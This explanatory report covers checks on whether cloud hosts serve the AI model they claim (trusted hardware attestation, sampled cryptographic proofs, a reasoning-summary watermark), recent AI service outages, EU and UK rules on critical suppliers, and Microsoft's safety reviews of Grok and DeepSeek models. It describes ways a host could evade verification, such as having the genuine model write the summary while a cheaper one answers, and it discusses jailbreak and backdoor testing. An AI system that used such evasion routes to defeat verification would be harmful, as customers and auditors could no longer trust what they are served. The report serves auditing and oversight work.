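Cai and colleagues see more promise in trusted execution environments, protected areas of a chip that the machine's operator cannot read or alter. When the host loads its serving software and the model's weights, the hardware calculates a hash of them, a short code that changes if any part of either changes. It then signs the hash with a key built into the chip, producing an attestation. A customer who knows the correct hash can check the attestation before sending a prompt. The customer's encrypted connection also has to end inside the protected area, or a host could attest one server and answer from another.

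The slowdown from this protection appears modest. Cai and colleagues ran a small Llama model on one Nvidia H100 chip. With 64 simultaneous requests, the protected version produced 943 tokens per second, about 3 percent fewer than the 971 produced without protection. The wait for the first token rose from 68 to 79 milliseconds. With a single request at a time, the output rate fell by about 15 percent. These figures may not apply to a frontier model, which runs on many chips that constantly exchange data. Nvidia's technology also does not protect the Amazon and Google chips on which Anthropic runs some copies of Claude.

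Trusted hardware prevents the evasions that undermine black-box tests, because a host cannot attest to a model it is not running. But customers have to trust the chip maker, and someone has to publish the correct hash and let outsiders inspect the serving software. Attestation also does not verify that the model's answers are right. It would not have caught the compiler fault that degraded Claude in 2025, because Anthropic was running the weights and software it intended to run.

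Cryptography can verify a host's work without special hardware. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) has the host prove that it processed a small, selected share of requests correctly. Proving every request would be far too slow, but checking a few is enough to catch a host that cheats regularly. The method can detect model substitution, excessive quantization and overcharging for tokens, and it reduced throughput by less than 1 percent in the researchers' experiments. Like trusted hardware, it works only if the host agrees to take part.

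### Reasoning summaries and closed models

Most of the software tests above need a reference copy of the model, which outsiders cannot get for closed models such as Claude or GPT. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, October 2026) proposes giving a trusted auditor access once, before the service opens. After that, the auditor needs only the text that customers receive.

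The method, called SUMMARK, uses the short summaries of a model's reasoning that some services show next to the answer. The auditor uses a secret key to choose a set of tokens for each model and trains a small add-on that makes the model use those tokens more often in its summaries. The answer itself carries no mark. To check a reply, the auditor counts the marked tokens in its summary and calculates

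Z = (marked tokens found − average for genuine summaries of that length) / standard deviation

Suppose that genuine summaries of 200 tokens contain 80 marked tokens on average, with a standard deviation of 7. A summary with 78 marked tokens scores −0.3, which is unremarkable, while one with 50 scores −4.3, which suggests that another model wrote it. The auditor can apply the test to a single reply, without sending special questions that a host might recognize.

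Zhang and colleagues report that SUMMARK reliably detected swaps between model families and between sizes within a family, with few false alarms. They treat a quantized copy as the same model and assess it separately. Heavy rewriting of the summaries weakens the signal.

The test's main weakness is that it checks the summary, not the answer. A host could have the genuine model write the summary and a cheaper one write the answer. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest attestation or technical links between the summary and the answer as a remedy. They also assume that the host can use the add-on without extracting the auditor's secrets, and leave the design of that protection to others. For Claude on Bedrock, both Anthropic and AWS would have to cooperate.

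### What hosts and developers would have to publish

Outsiders cannot answer some questions about a hosted model, however many requests they send. If a host substitutes 1 percent of its answers at random, an audit of 200 requests has about a 13 percent chance (0.99²⁰⁰) of receiving no substituted answers. The host can look up the true share in its routing logs.

| Question | Who can check now | What outsiders would need |
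|---|---|---|
| Does an endpoint run the open-weight model it names? | Anyone with a reference copy, within the limits of the tests | The host's number format, software version, default settings and hidden instructions |
| Does an endpoint run the closed model it names? | The host, and the developer by testing as a customer | Fresh answers from the developer's reference copy, or the correct hash and an attestation |
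| How many requests went to a different model? | The host | Attestation covering all traffic, or routing records checked by an independent auditor |
| Do answers get worse when servers are busy? | The host | The host's test results at different batch sizes |

Much of what hosts would need to publish is not especially sensitive. A dated list of changes to number formats, software versions and default settings, along with their current values, would let auditors configure their reference copies correctly and raise fewer false alarms. Token probabilities would help the tests detect smaller differences. A host could also let auditors set the seed, the starting number that determines a model's random choices. *DiFR* (2025) distinguishes checks that use a shared seed from tests that only compare distributions of answers. With a shared seed, an auditor can compare the host's reply with the reference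 copy's reply token by token, allowing for small differences caused by rounding.

The developer of a closed model has to supply the standard of comparison. Anthropic, for example, has its own copy of Claude, so it could run the rank test on Bedrock with 100 ordinary paid requests and publish the result for every host. Customers would have to trust Anthropic's account of the test, but an independent auditor could repeat it if Anthropic answered fresh prompts from a reference copy on request. A fixed list of published prompts would be less useful because a host could recognize them.

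Developers would also have to say how much their own copies vary, as Moonshot did for Kimi K2 Thinking. For attestation, a developer would publish the hash of each approved version. A hash does not reveal the weights, so Anthropic and OpenAI could publish one even for a closed model.

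## Outages of 2025 and 2026 and the financial rules on critical suppliers

An outage is easier to notice than a substituted model because requests visibly fail, but its cause can be just as hard for outsiders to find. AI services rent servers and networks from a small number of suppliers, and sometimes from one another, so a fault at one company can stop another company's product. Banks depend on many of the same suppliers, so the EU and the UK have given financial regulators direct powers over some of them. These powers go well beyond the service credits in a cloud contract.

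### The fault that emptied an address record at AWS

Late on October 19, 2025, a fault in AWS's Northern Virginia region caused a disruption that lasted about 14 and a half hours, until 2:20 p.m. the next day (all times here are Pacific). The disruption started in DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services use. Software finds DynamoDB through the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names into the numerical addresses of servers. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) explains how DynamoDB's DNS entry became empty.

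Two programs maintain these entries. The Planner regularly draws up a plan of which servers should receive traffic, and the Enactor applies it. Three copies of the Enactor work independently, so one can fail without stopping the others. Each copy checks only once, before it starts, that its plan is newer than the one in use.

The plan numbers in this example are invented, but the sequence is the one AWS describes. One Enactor picks up plan 10, passes the check and is then delayed by other updates. Meanwhile the Planner reaches plan 20, and a second Enactor quickly applies that plan everywhere and starts deleting very old ones. The first Enactor then overwrites plan 20 with plan 10, because its check is out of date. The second Enactor's clean-up deletes plan 10, which is now in use. This removed all of DynamoDB's addresses in the region at 11:48 pm and left the system in a state where no Enactor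 could repair the entry. Engineers found the source in 50 minutes and had restored the DNS information by 2:25 am.

Most of the disruption came after that repair. EC2, which rents out virtual machines, uses DynamoDB to keep track of its physical servers and had lost contact with many of them. So many servers tried to reconnect at once that their attempts expired before the system could process them. AWS had no established procedure for this, and engineers had to limit incoming work and restart machines selectively. New virtual machines then started without working network connections because the system that configures those connections had a backlog. This made health checks on AWS's load balancers unreliable, and the load balancers removed working servers from service. Virtual machines that were running before the fault stayed healthy.

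Perplexity, an AI search company, went down that morning, and its chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, attributed the failure to AWS. AWS's summary does not name any AI service, but it shows how an application could lose access to a working model. AWS's Security Token Service, which issues the temporary credentials that many programs use to sign their requests, had errors until 1:19 am and again from 8:31 to 9:59 am. Customers also could not open or update support cases until 2:40 am. Moving to another region would not have helped some customers of Redshift, a data analysis service, who could not run queries in any region for about an hour and a half because Redshift relied on a sign-in system in Northern Virginia.

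AWS was clearly responsible for this outage, since it wrote and ran all the software involved. Repeating the check immediately before each update would probably have prevented the first failure. AWS switched off the DNS automation worldwide until it could fix the fault. Its public explanation was not entirely voluntary, because AWS has committed to publishing a summary after events with "broad and significant customer impact" and keeping it available for at least five years. Such events include major network failures and those that affect a significant percentage of a service's infrastructure. The 2025 fault that misrouted a small share of Claude requests on Bedrock would probably not have qualified.

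### A supplier's maintenance stops ChatGPT

On July 23, 2026, ChatGPT, Codex (OpenAI's programming tool) and OpenAI's API produced more errors than usual for almost seven hours. OpenAI (2026) traced the errors to an infrastructure provider that it did not name. The provider's maintenance system extended a routine job to network devices it was not supposed to touch, including some that carried traffic in and out of whole regions, and removed the routes that directed the traffic.

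OpenAI's engineers began moving traffic away from the affected region about an hour after the errors started, and the provider reversed the change by 11:26 am. Then the provider's automatic defences against denial-of-service attacks, which flood a network with traffic, activated in other regions and dropped legitimate requests. OpenAI had to ask the provider to lift these defences.

OpenAI could not have prevented the maintenance error, but it could have limited the damage. It has promised to add backup regions for more of its services and to automate more of the switching. OpenAI explained the fault well, but a company that keeps Claude as a backup for ChatGPT cannot tell from the explanation whether Claude uses the same provider, so it cannot judge its own exposure.

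### Three failures in one morning

On September 3, 2026, Claude, Grok and ChatGPT failed in overlapping hours. SpaceXAI, the AI business of Elon Musk's SpaceX, makes Grok.

| Company | Began | Ended | Services affected | Cause given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 6:23 am | 9:16 am | Claude's website, API, Claude Code and Claude Cowork | An "infrastructure issue" |
| SpaceXAI | 6:30 am | 10:05 am | Grok's website, apps and API, and Grok on X | An outage at its Memphis data centre |
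| OpenAI | 7:43 am | 9:55 am | ChatGPT and Codex | A routing error |

The companies disclosed little else. Anthropic listed Claude Mythos 5.1, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 as affected and said it had found the cause and deployed a fix, but it declined to comment to WIRED. SpaceXAI did not explain what had gone wrong in Memphis. OpenAI told WIRED that it had put a solution in place by about 8:17 am. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that OpenAI later recorded a second period of errors, for which it gave no cause. ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* says OpenAI's trouble ended at 9:15 am, while Info-Tech Research Group's *Overlapping AI Outages Expose an Enterprise Resilience Gap* gives the later time in the table.

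No company identified a common cause in the days that followed. One possibility is a failure at a shared supplier. Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to rent all the computing capacity of Colossus 1, a SpaceXAI data centre in Memphis, and Epoch AI's *Satellite Explorer* lists Anthropic as the site's user. Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) notes that SpaceXAI apologized for the September outage to Grok's users and to its "impacted compute partners", without naming the partners. Claude and Grok also failed within about seven minutes of each other.

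The details fit this explanation less well. If Anthropic rents all of Colossus 1, Grok presumably runs somewhere else, so the fault would have had to affect both sites or something they share. Anthropic planned to use the Memphis chips for its Pro and Max subscribers, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), but the outage also affected business customers of its API. Losing those chips could have pushed subscribers' requests onto servers that the API uses, but Anthropic has not said that this happened. No public information connects OpenAI to the Memphis site.

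A large cloud could also have been the shared supplier. 9to5Google suggested Microsoft Azure that morning, because all three companies use it and user complaints about it had risen. But Microsoft, AWS and Google Cloud reported no downtime, and the network company Cloudflare told ITPro that its services were working normally. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* does not rule out a dependency that public status pages don't show. OpenAI's July outage shows that such dependencies exist, since only OpenAI's own account revealed that a supplier was involved.

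Another theory is that users of Claude and Grok moved to ChatGPT and overloaded it. The order of events fits, because ChatGPT failed more than an hour after the others. A surge in traffic could expose a previously harmless routing error, but OpenAI did not mention a surge. The theory also cannot explain why Claude and Grok failed almost together, which would require a shared supplier or a coincidence.

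The failures may also have been unrelated. If Claude and Grok each had one outage a day, starting at a random time, the two outages would start within seven minutes of each other on about 1 percent of days, or three or four times a year. Such coincidences would be more common if outages cluster in working hours, as they probably do, because traffic is heavy then and engineers are making changes. They would be less common if either service has serious outages less than once a day.

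The cause of the failures made little difference that morning to customers whose backup plan was to switch between these services. Cursor, a programming tool that offers several companies' models, confirmed that the Grok and Claude failures had caused an outage in its own service. Claude on Bedrock may have been a better backup than ChatGPT, since AWS reported no problems and runs its own copy of the model. Claude Platform on AWS was a less certain backup because it can run on Anthropic's primary cloud.

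### How often AI services fail

Ookla, which runs the outage-tracking site Downdetector, tried to measure how often users notice failures by analysing 3.72 million reports that people in the United States submitted between January 1, 2025 and April 16, 2026. It counted a "high-signal disruption day" whenever a service received more than ten times its median number of daily reports. The combined count for ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot rose from six in the first quarter of 2025 to 16 in the last quarter of that year and 51 in the first quarter of 2026, according to Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026).

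These are service-days, so a day on which three services fail counts three times. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51, Gemini for seven, Copilot for three and ChatGPT for two. Without Claude, the count for early 2026 would be 12, which is still at least double the figure for a year earlier but a much smaller increase.

The way Ookla set the threshold inflates Claude's number. Almost nobody reported problems with Claude during about the first 195 of the study's 471 days, before mid-July 2025. If each of those days had fewer reports than any later day, the median for the whole study is the 41st-quietest of the 276 days after mid-July. Ookla's threshold for Claude is therefore ten times the number of reports on an unusually quiet day. As Claude gained users, the same failure would also have produced more reports and crossed the threshold more easily.

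The method has the opposite effect on ChatGPT, which already had many users when the study began. ChatGPT had only two high-signal days in early 2026, but it accounted for four of the five largest days in the data, including one in December 2025 with about 68,000 reports. The figures are therefore a poor guide to which service is more reliable.

User reports also cannot show whose fault a failure was, because a person whose login fails may blame the chatbot when the problem is at a cloud provider or on a home network. Reports can even appear without a confirmed failure, as on September 3, when complaints about Gemini rose sharply but Google recorded no incident. NoCode.tech's *User-reported AI disruptions surged 85% in a year* argues that people who build applications should consider user reports anyway, because their own users do not care whether the cause was a broken server or a usage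 limit. That is reasonable for deciding whether to have a backup, but user reports do not help a regulator decide which supplier to investigate. The companies' own logs would be much better evidence for that.

### The EU's oversight of critical suppliers

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 17, 2025. Most of its duties fall on banks, insurers and other financial companies, but it also lets EU authorities oversee technology suppliers that the financial sector could not easily do without. The three European Supervisory Authorities, which cover banking, insurance and securities markets, designate these suppliers. They consider how much a large failure would disrupt financial services, how important the supplier's financial customers are, whether those customers use it for critical functions, and how easily the customers could switch.

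The EU authorities published their first list of critical suppliers on November 18, 2025, about four weeks after the AWS outage, although work on it had begun long before. The list names 19 companies, including the European subsidiaries of AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. A bank therefore has a supplier under direct EU oversight if it uses Claude through AWS's Bedrock service, but not if it buys Claude from Anthropic, unless the authorities add Anthropic in one of their yearly updates.

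One of the three authorities acts as Lead Overseer for each designated company. It can demand documents, open investigations, inspect premises and recommend changes, for example to security or the use of subcontractors. If a company does not cooperate with an information request or an inspection, the overseer can fine it up to 1 percent of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay, for up to six months.

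The overseer cannot fine a cloud provider for rejecting its recommendations. The provider has 60 days to accept them or explain why it will not, and the overseer can publicize a refusal that it finds poorly justified. As a last resort, national supervisors can order banks to suspend or end their use of the service. That would be drastic for a company the size of AWS, because the banks would have to move their systems elsewhere, and the authorities designated AWS partly because moving is difficult.

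DORA requires a bank to report a serious incident even when the fault is at its cloud provider. The bank must notify its supervisor within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. A fuller report follows within 72 hours and a final one about a month later. The cloud provider must help the bank during the incident, either free or at a price agreed in advance. Cloud providers must also report significant incidents themselves under NIS2, the EU's general cybersecurity law.

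Banks must test the systems behind their critical functions at least once a year. The most important banks must also hire testers to imitate a real attack on their live systems at least every three years. Suppliers have to take part when the test covers their services. These tests could reveal that a bank has no working substitute for a model. They are less likely to find a fault like the one in DynamoDB, which depended on an unusual delay inside AWS's software.

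DORA also sets some of the terms in a bank's contract with its supplier. For critical functions, the contract must include rights to inspect and audit the supplier, notice of developments that could affect the service, and enough time to move to another supplier when the contract ends. Banks must also keep a register of their technology contracts, including important subcontractors. On September 3, for example, a bank using Claude directly would have wanted to know whether Anthropic was processing its requests in Memphis. DORA gives the bank a reason to ask and a stronger position in contract negotiations.

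### The UK's critical third parties regime

The UK has a separate regime for "critical third parties", and its detailed rules took effect on January 1, 2025. The Treasury designates suppliers after consulting the financial regulators. It can designate a supplier only if a failure of the supplier's services could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) then supervise the supplier's services to financial firms.

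The regulators can make rules for a designated company, demand information, order an independent review and give directions. They cannot fine it, but they can censure it publicly and restrict or ban its services to financial firms. The company has to map the people, technology and suppliers that its most important services depend on, manage changes systematically, and test every year whether it could keep operating through a severe disruption. Unlike DORA, the UK rules require the supplier itself to report serious incidents to the regulators and the affected firms. If designated, AWS would have had to report an outage like the one in October 2025.

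AWS had no such duty at the time, because the regime applies only to providers that the Treasury has designated, and it had not designated any. The outage affected British banks, including Lloyds, and the chair of the House of Commons Treasury Committee wrote to the government to ask why it had not designated AWS. In January 2026, a year after the rules took effect, the committee reported that the Treasury had still not designated any company. It called on the Treasury to designate, by the end of 2026, the AI and cloud providers that are critical to the financial sector.

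### Whether the rules reach wrong answers

A European bank might use Claude on Bedrock to help screen payments for fraud, and a fault in the serving stack could make some of the answers wrong for several weeks while the service stays online. DORA was written mainly to deal with cyberattacks and outages, but parts of it are broad enough to cover such a fault.

Under DORA, an incident can be harm to the "integrity" of data or the bank's own services, as well as an outage. To count as major, it generally has to affect a critical service and pass at least two further thresholds, such as lasting more than 24 hours or costing more than €100,000. Weeks of faulty fraud screening could qualify. But no deadline begins until the bank notices the problem, and even Anthropic took weeks to notice a similar one in 2025.

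The contract rules offer a more practical route. DORA requires contracts for critical functions to include "precise quantitative and qualitative performance targets". A bank could argue that an uptime target alone does not meet this requirement for a model, and ask for a minimum test score as well. But DORA does not specify what the targets must measure, so a host could answer that availability and speed are enough. The Lead Overseer reviews the quality of a designated company's services as well as their security and availability, so it could ask AWS how it tests models on Bedrock after installing new software. This looks like the strongest power in either regime for dealing with wrong answers, though it leads only to a recommendation.

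The UK rules are harder to apply, because an incident has to cause "serious disruption" to an important service, or seriously harm the integrity or availability of firms' assets, which include their data. A model that gives slightly worse answers might do neither. The duty to manage changes is more promising, because it would apply to a compiler update or a new routing system before anything went wrong. For now, British regulators deal with wrong answers mainly through the banks. Under its principles on model risk, the PRA expects the larger banks to validate models they buy as well as those they build, even though banks have the least access to the serving stack.

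Regulators' statements about AI suppliers have focused on financial firms' dependence on them. In a 2024 survey of financial firms by the Bank of England and the FCA, the three most common cloud providers made up 73 percent of those named, and the three most common model providers made up 44 percent. In April 2025, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the whole financial system, warned that relying on a few AI suppliers could create systemic risk, especially if firms could not switch quickly. The Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, raised similar concerns in October 2025 and found that many authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring the use of AI.

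Switching suppliers is a sensible precaution against an outage, but it only partly protects against wrong answers. A bank that uses Claude through Bedrock would avoid a fault in AWS's serving software by moving to another host, but any fault in Claude itself would remain. Without its own tests, the bank would have no reason to move.

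## What Microsoft tests before it offers another company's model

A host can prevent some harm before a model reaches customers by testing it, adding filters, limiting who gets access or declining to sell it. Microsoft faced these choices in 2025 and 2026 with R1, an open-weight reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and with several Grok models from xAI, now called SpaceXAI. It offered all of them, but it delayed one and attached unusually frank warnings to others.

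### Two tiers in one catalogue

Microsoft divides the more than 1,900 models in Foundry, which it called Azure AI Foundry in 2025, into two tiers. Microsoft itself sells the first tier, the Azure Direct Models, which its uptime promise covers. The second tier, "partners and community", is much larger and includes Claude and hundreds of open-weight models from Hugging Face, a site where developers publish models.

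| | Sold directly by Microsoft | Partners and community |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | GPT, Grok, DeepSeek | Claude, models from Hugging Face |
| Terms | Microsoft's, with additions for some models | The provider's |
| Support | Microsoft | Usually the provider, but Microsoft for Claude |
| Safety evaluation by Microsoft | Yes | No |
| Customer expected to run its own tests | Yes | Yes |

According to Microsoft's *Safety evaluations transparency note*, models outside the first tier, including Anthropic's Claude models, "have not been evaluated by Microsoft". The first tier shows that Microsoft tested a model, not how well the model did. Microsoft evaluates Grok and sells it directly, but Grok 4 scored lower than Claude Sonnet 4.5 on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests that a safe model should refuse. Future of Life Institute's *Stanford's HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025), which lists results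 from Stanford University's tests, gives Grok 4 a score of 0.40 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 a score of 0.92, where 1 is the safest.

The developer can keep some control even in the first tier. Grok customers must follow xAI's acceptable use policy as well as Microsoft's terms, and Microsoft gives xAI the right to enforce that policy.

### DeepSeek R1, listed within days

Microsoft added R1 to its catalogue on January 29, 2025 (Xinhua, *Microsoft brings DeepSeek to its cloud*, 2025), nine days after DeepSeek released the model. Çıtak (2025), in *Microsoft tests Grok 4 in restricted Azure preview*, calls this unusually fast and credits Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, with speeding up the tests and the launch.

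Microsoft's *DeepSeek R1 is now available on Azure AI Foundry* lists the checks: red-teaming, automated assessments of the model's behaviour, and security reviews. It gives no scores and describes no failures, so a customer could not tell from it how R1 did. Microsoft turned on its content filter by default but let customers opt out.

The security reviews looked for a different danger, malicious code in a model's files. VPN Central's *Microsoft says Azure AI Foundry scans high-visibility AI models for malware* reports that Microsoft also checks prominent models for backdoors and tampering, but warns that no scan can detect every malicious action. Microsoft's *Securing generative AI models on Azure AI Foundry* adds that the models run on Microsoft's own servers with no live connection to their developers. (Claude, which Anthropic operates on Foundry, is now an exception.) This was a good answer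 to customers who worried about sending data to a Chinese company, but it doesn't show whether R1 would help someone plan a crime. R1 scored 0.47 on HarmBench in the Stanford results, only a little better than Grok 4.

### Grok 4, held back and then sold with a warning

Microsoft was more cautious with Grok 4. It had offered Grok 3 since May 2025, with the same service level agreements as other Azure-hosted models, according to Digital Watch's *Microsoft brings Grok AI to Azure*. xAI released Grok 4 on July 9, the same week Grok praised Hitler on X. The Verge reported in *Microsoft is cautiously onboarding Grok 4 following Hitler concerns* (2025) that Microsoft spent July red-teaming the new model, and that an unnamed source called some of the early results "very ugly". Microsoft prepared a private preview for a handful of customers instead of a general launch. It would not comment on the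 record, so the evidence that the test results led to the restriction comes from The Verge's reporting.

Microsoft lifted the restriction in September and opened Grok 4 to all Foundry customers, with the content filter on by default. Microsoft's *Grok 4 is now available in Azure AI Foundry* says the release followed a month of safety work with xAI. Microsoft does not say what changed in that month or whether the model itself became safer.

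Microsoft's *Grok 4* (2025), the model's page in the catalogue, warns that Grok 4 was "less aligned" than the other models Microsoft had evaluated and sold directly. Grok 4 was more likely to produce harmful content and scored lower on safety tests and on tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Microsoft also warned that Grok 4 might produce explicit content more readily than other models.

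Later versions came with similar findings, but Microsoft tightened the conditions of use.

| Model | Microsoft's finding | Conditions on Azure |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | "Less aligned" than other directly sold models | Private preview first; customers "should" use the filter and safety instructions |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | May show increased risks in safety tests | A built-in safety prompt that customers cannot turn off |
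| Grok 4.20 | "Less safe" than other directly sold models | Customers must use the filter and safety instructions |
| Grok 4.3 | "Less safe", with significantly more successful jailbreaks | Customers must use the filter and safety instructions |

A safety prompt is a set of instructions that the model receives along with the customer's text. It is a weaker barrier than a filter, which can still block the reply after a user has persuaded the model to ignore its instructions. By default, Microsoft's filter looks for hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm, but it does not target dangerous help with cyberattacks, biology or chemistry. Microsoft concedes in *grok-4-20-reasoning* that the required safeguards "will probably not mitigate all the risks". It still made that model generally available, the status it gives to products ready for normal business use.

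It is also unclear how Microsoft enforces the requirement. Its general Foundry manual describes a switch that turns the filter off for an individual endpoint, and warns that with some interfaces the filter runs only if the customer adds it. Neither the Grok 4.20 page nor Microsoft's *grok-4.3* mentions a technical block on turning the filter off. Microsoft may have one, or it may rely on customers to follow the terms.

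### After the image-abuse scandal

Grok generated about 3 million non-consensual sexualized images on X between December 29, 2025 and January 9, 2026, and about 23,000 of them probably depicted minors, according to the OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026). X announced restrictions on January 14, Kapoor reported in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (2026).

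Microsoft does not appear to have commented publicly on the scandal, and it kept adding Grok models. On February 27, seven weeks after the period covered by the OECD's figures, it made Grok 4 generally available and introduced Grok 4.1 Fast. Its announcement, *Grok 4.0 Goes GA in Microsoft Foundry and Grok 4.1 Fast Arrives* (Moneypenny, 2026), does not mention the scandal. Microsoft announced the safety prompt that customers cannot turn off in the same post. The prompt may have been a response to what had happened on X, but Microsoft said only that it would provide "enhanced safety and enterprise reliability".

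Microsoft's decision is defensible because the Grok 4, 4.20 and 4.3 models on Foundry can read images but produce only text, so nobody could have used them to make the pictures that spread on X. The scandal was still relevant to a host deciding how far to rely on xAI's safeguards, since xAI had added restrictions only after a public outcry. Microsoft's tests had already shown in September 2025 that Grok was prone to explicit content.

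Microsoft has since extended its use of Grok. Version 4.6 reached Foundry in late August 2026 (Jin, 2026, *Grok 4.6 Илона Маска добрался до Microsoft Foundry*). In September, Microsoft added Grok to its Copilot assistant in Word and Excel, with instructions meant to keep it professional (Windows Central, *Grok is officially inside Microsoft Word and Excel*). Because Microsoft makes Word and Excel itself, it cannot leave the choice of safeguards in them to a customer's developers.

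### What the safety rankings measure

On June 20, 2025, Microsoft also began publishing safety rankings of models in its catalogue. *Start your Trustworthy AI Development with Safety Leaderboards in Azure AI Foundry* (Liu, 2025) presents them as a way to weigh safety alongside quality, speed and cost. One chart plots each model's safety against its quality, so a customer can set a minimum level of safety and pick the most capable model that meets it.

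The main ranking uses HarmBench. Microsoft sends the model requests for help with things like cybercrime, chemical weapons, harassment and copyright violations, and an automated judge decides whether each reply is harmful. The score is

attack success rate = harmful replies / requests sent

A model that gives 40 harmful replies to 400 requests has an attack success rate of 10 percent, and lower is better. The name is misleading because Microsoft sends the requests without any attack technique, according to its *Model benchmarks*. It also turns its content filters off. The original HarmBench used 16 kinds of attack, according to Stanford AIMS's *HarmBench*. Microsoft's version therefore measures how readily a model complies with plain requests. A model could refuse all 400 and still comply when someone uses a well-known jailbreak.

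This makes one of Microsoft's warnings confusing. The Grok 4.3 page refers customers to the quality and safety chart for evidence of "significantly higher jailbreak success rates", but under the published method, the chart's HarmBench requests contain no jailbreaks. Microsoft may have tested jailbreaks separately in its internal review. If so, labeling those results separately would help customers.

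Two smaller rankings also need careful interpretation. ToxiGen tests whether a model can recognize hateful statements about 13 minority groups, which is a different skill from refusing to write them. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) measures what a model knows about hazardous topics in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Microsoft ranks models lower for having more of this knowledge, but a model that has it and refuses dangerous requests could be safer in practice than one that lacks it and tries to answer them.

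Customers can reasonably use the rankings to spot large differences, but small ones mean little. With 400 requests and an attack success rate of 10 percent, the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points, so models at 8 and 10 percent are practically tied. Stanford also classes HarmBench as saturated, meaning it no longer separates the best models well. Averaging over several tests can hide the differences that remain. In the Stanford results, Grok 4 averaged 0.84 over five tests and GPT-5 averaged 0.98, but on HarmBench alone they scored 0.40 and 0.98.

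The rankings give priority to the models that Microsoft sells directly, so they are less useful to a customer considering the rest of the catalogue. They also describe a model on its own, without the instructions, data and filters that a finished application would have. To test a finished application, Microsoft offers an automated test in which one copy of OpenAI's GPT-4o attacks the customer's application and another grades the replies. Microsoft compared the grades with people's judgments of English texts and found close agreement on sexual content and self-harm, but less on violence and hate. It recommends that human experts review the results.

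### Whose models the safety frameworks cover

Besides offensive language, a host might test for capabilities that could cause a catastrophe, such as helping to build a biological weapon. The largest AI companies have published frontier safety frameworks, which describe how they look for such capabilities and what they do if they find them. The frameworks of the three big cloud providers mainly cover models the providers develop themselves.

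Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) applies to "Microsoft's most advanced AI models". It also applies to another company's model when Microsoft substantially fine-tunes it, meaning that the extra training uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If Microsoft does not know the original figure, it assumes 10²⁵ operations, which puts the threshold at about 3.3 × 10²⁴. Serving Grok without retraining it does not meet this threshold. A broader clause covers "any model that is in scope for frontier model requirements under applicable laws". Read literally, that could include other companies' models, but the laws named in the framework place their main duties on developers, so Microsoft probably means its own models.

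In its Frontier Model Safety Framework, Amazon is more explicit about scope, promising safeguards for "frontier AI models developed by Amazon". The framework does not oblige Amazon to test Claude, although Amazon did test Claude Fable 5 in 2026.

Google's scope is less clearly worded. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares developers' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). It quotes version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, which refers to "frontier AI models or systems" that may pose a heightened risk of severe harm but does not specify whose. METR describes all the policies it compares as developers' plans for evaluating "their models", which suggests that Google's does not extend to models the company only hosts.

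Developers' own frameworks can fill this gap, but not every developer has one. In December 2025, METR counted twelve companies with such a policy, including xAI but not DeepSeek. Customers using DeepSeek's R1 on Azure were therefore using a model that no framework from DeepSeek or Microsoft clearly covered.

Microsoft also has broader rules for AI. It bases its reviews of the models it sells directly on its internal Responsible AI Standard, and a recent revision set separate requirements for models, platform services and applications, according to its *Responsible AI Transparency Report*. The newest rules, in Microsoft AI's draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* from September 2026, cover only "MAI Models", the family that Microsoft trains itself, so they would not apply to Grok or Claude on Foundry. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) describes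 the code as a 37-page document about keeping humans in control, meant to guide model development from 2027.

### Hosts as a second check

The Grok pages are good evidence that a host can be a useful second check on a developer. Microsoft earns money from Grok, yet it told customers that the model was less safe than the alternatives and put the warning where they choose a model. A developer has less reason to publish such an unfavourable comparison.

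Microsoft has also reviewed another company's models before their release. Microsoft's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* describes a joint safety board with OpenAI that examined GPT-4 and other models. A review at that stage can delay a model everywhere, but Grok 4 was already public when Microsoft held it back, so Microsoft could protect only its own customers.

Hosts also have a financial reason to approve models. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft adds Grok 4 to Azure AI Foundry following cautious trials* points out that much of these platforms' appeal to customers is their wide choice of models. A host earns nothing from a model it turns away. Every Grok model that Microsoft publicly described as less safe still went on sale. Microsoft may have quietly rejected other models, but it has not published a score or finding that would lead it to refuse one. Without a published threshold, outsiders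 cannot tell whether the review ever affects which models Microsoft offers or only how it words the warning.

Microsoft's interests could also bias its judgment in the other direction. Verdict's *Microsoft AI safety ranking* notes that Microsoft had invested around $14 billion in OpenAI while selling competitors' models. The Stanford results give some independent support to Microsoft's finding about Grok. Using public tests for the rankings also helps, because other people can repeat the tests.

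Another objection is that hosts duplicate work. Developers already run many of these tests, and EU law requires some developers to do so. If three clouds each repeat the full set, they delay a launch and learn little. The criticism is fair when a host reruns HarmBench on the same weights. It is weaker when a host tests its own set-up, since only Microsoft can check how Grok behaves behind Microsoft's safety prompt and filter.

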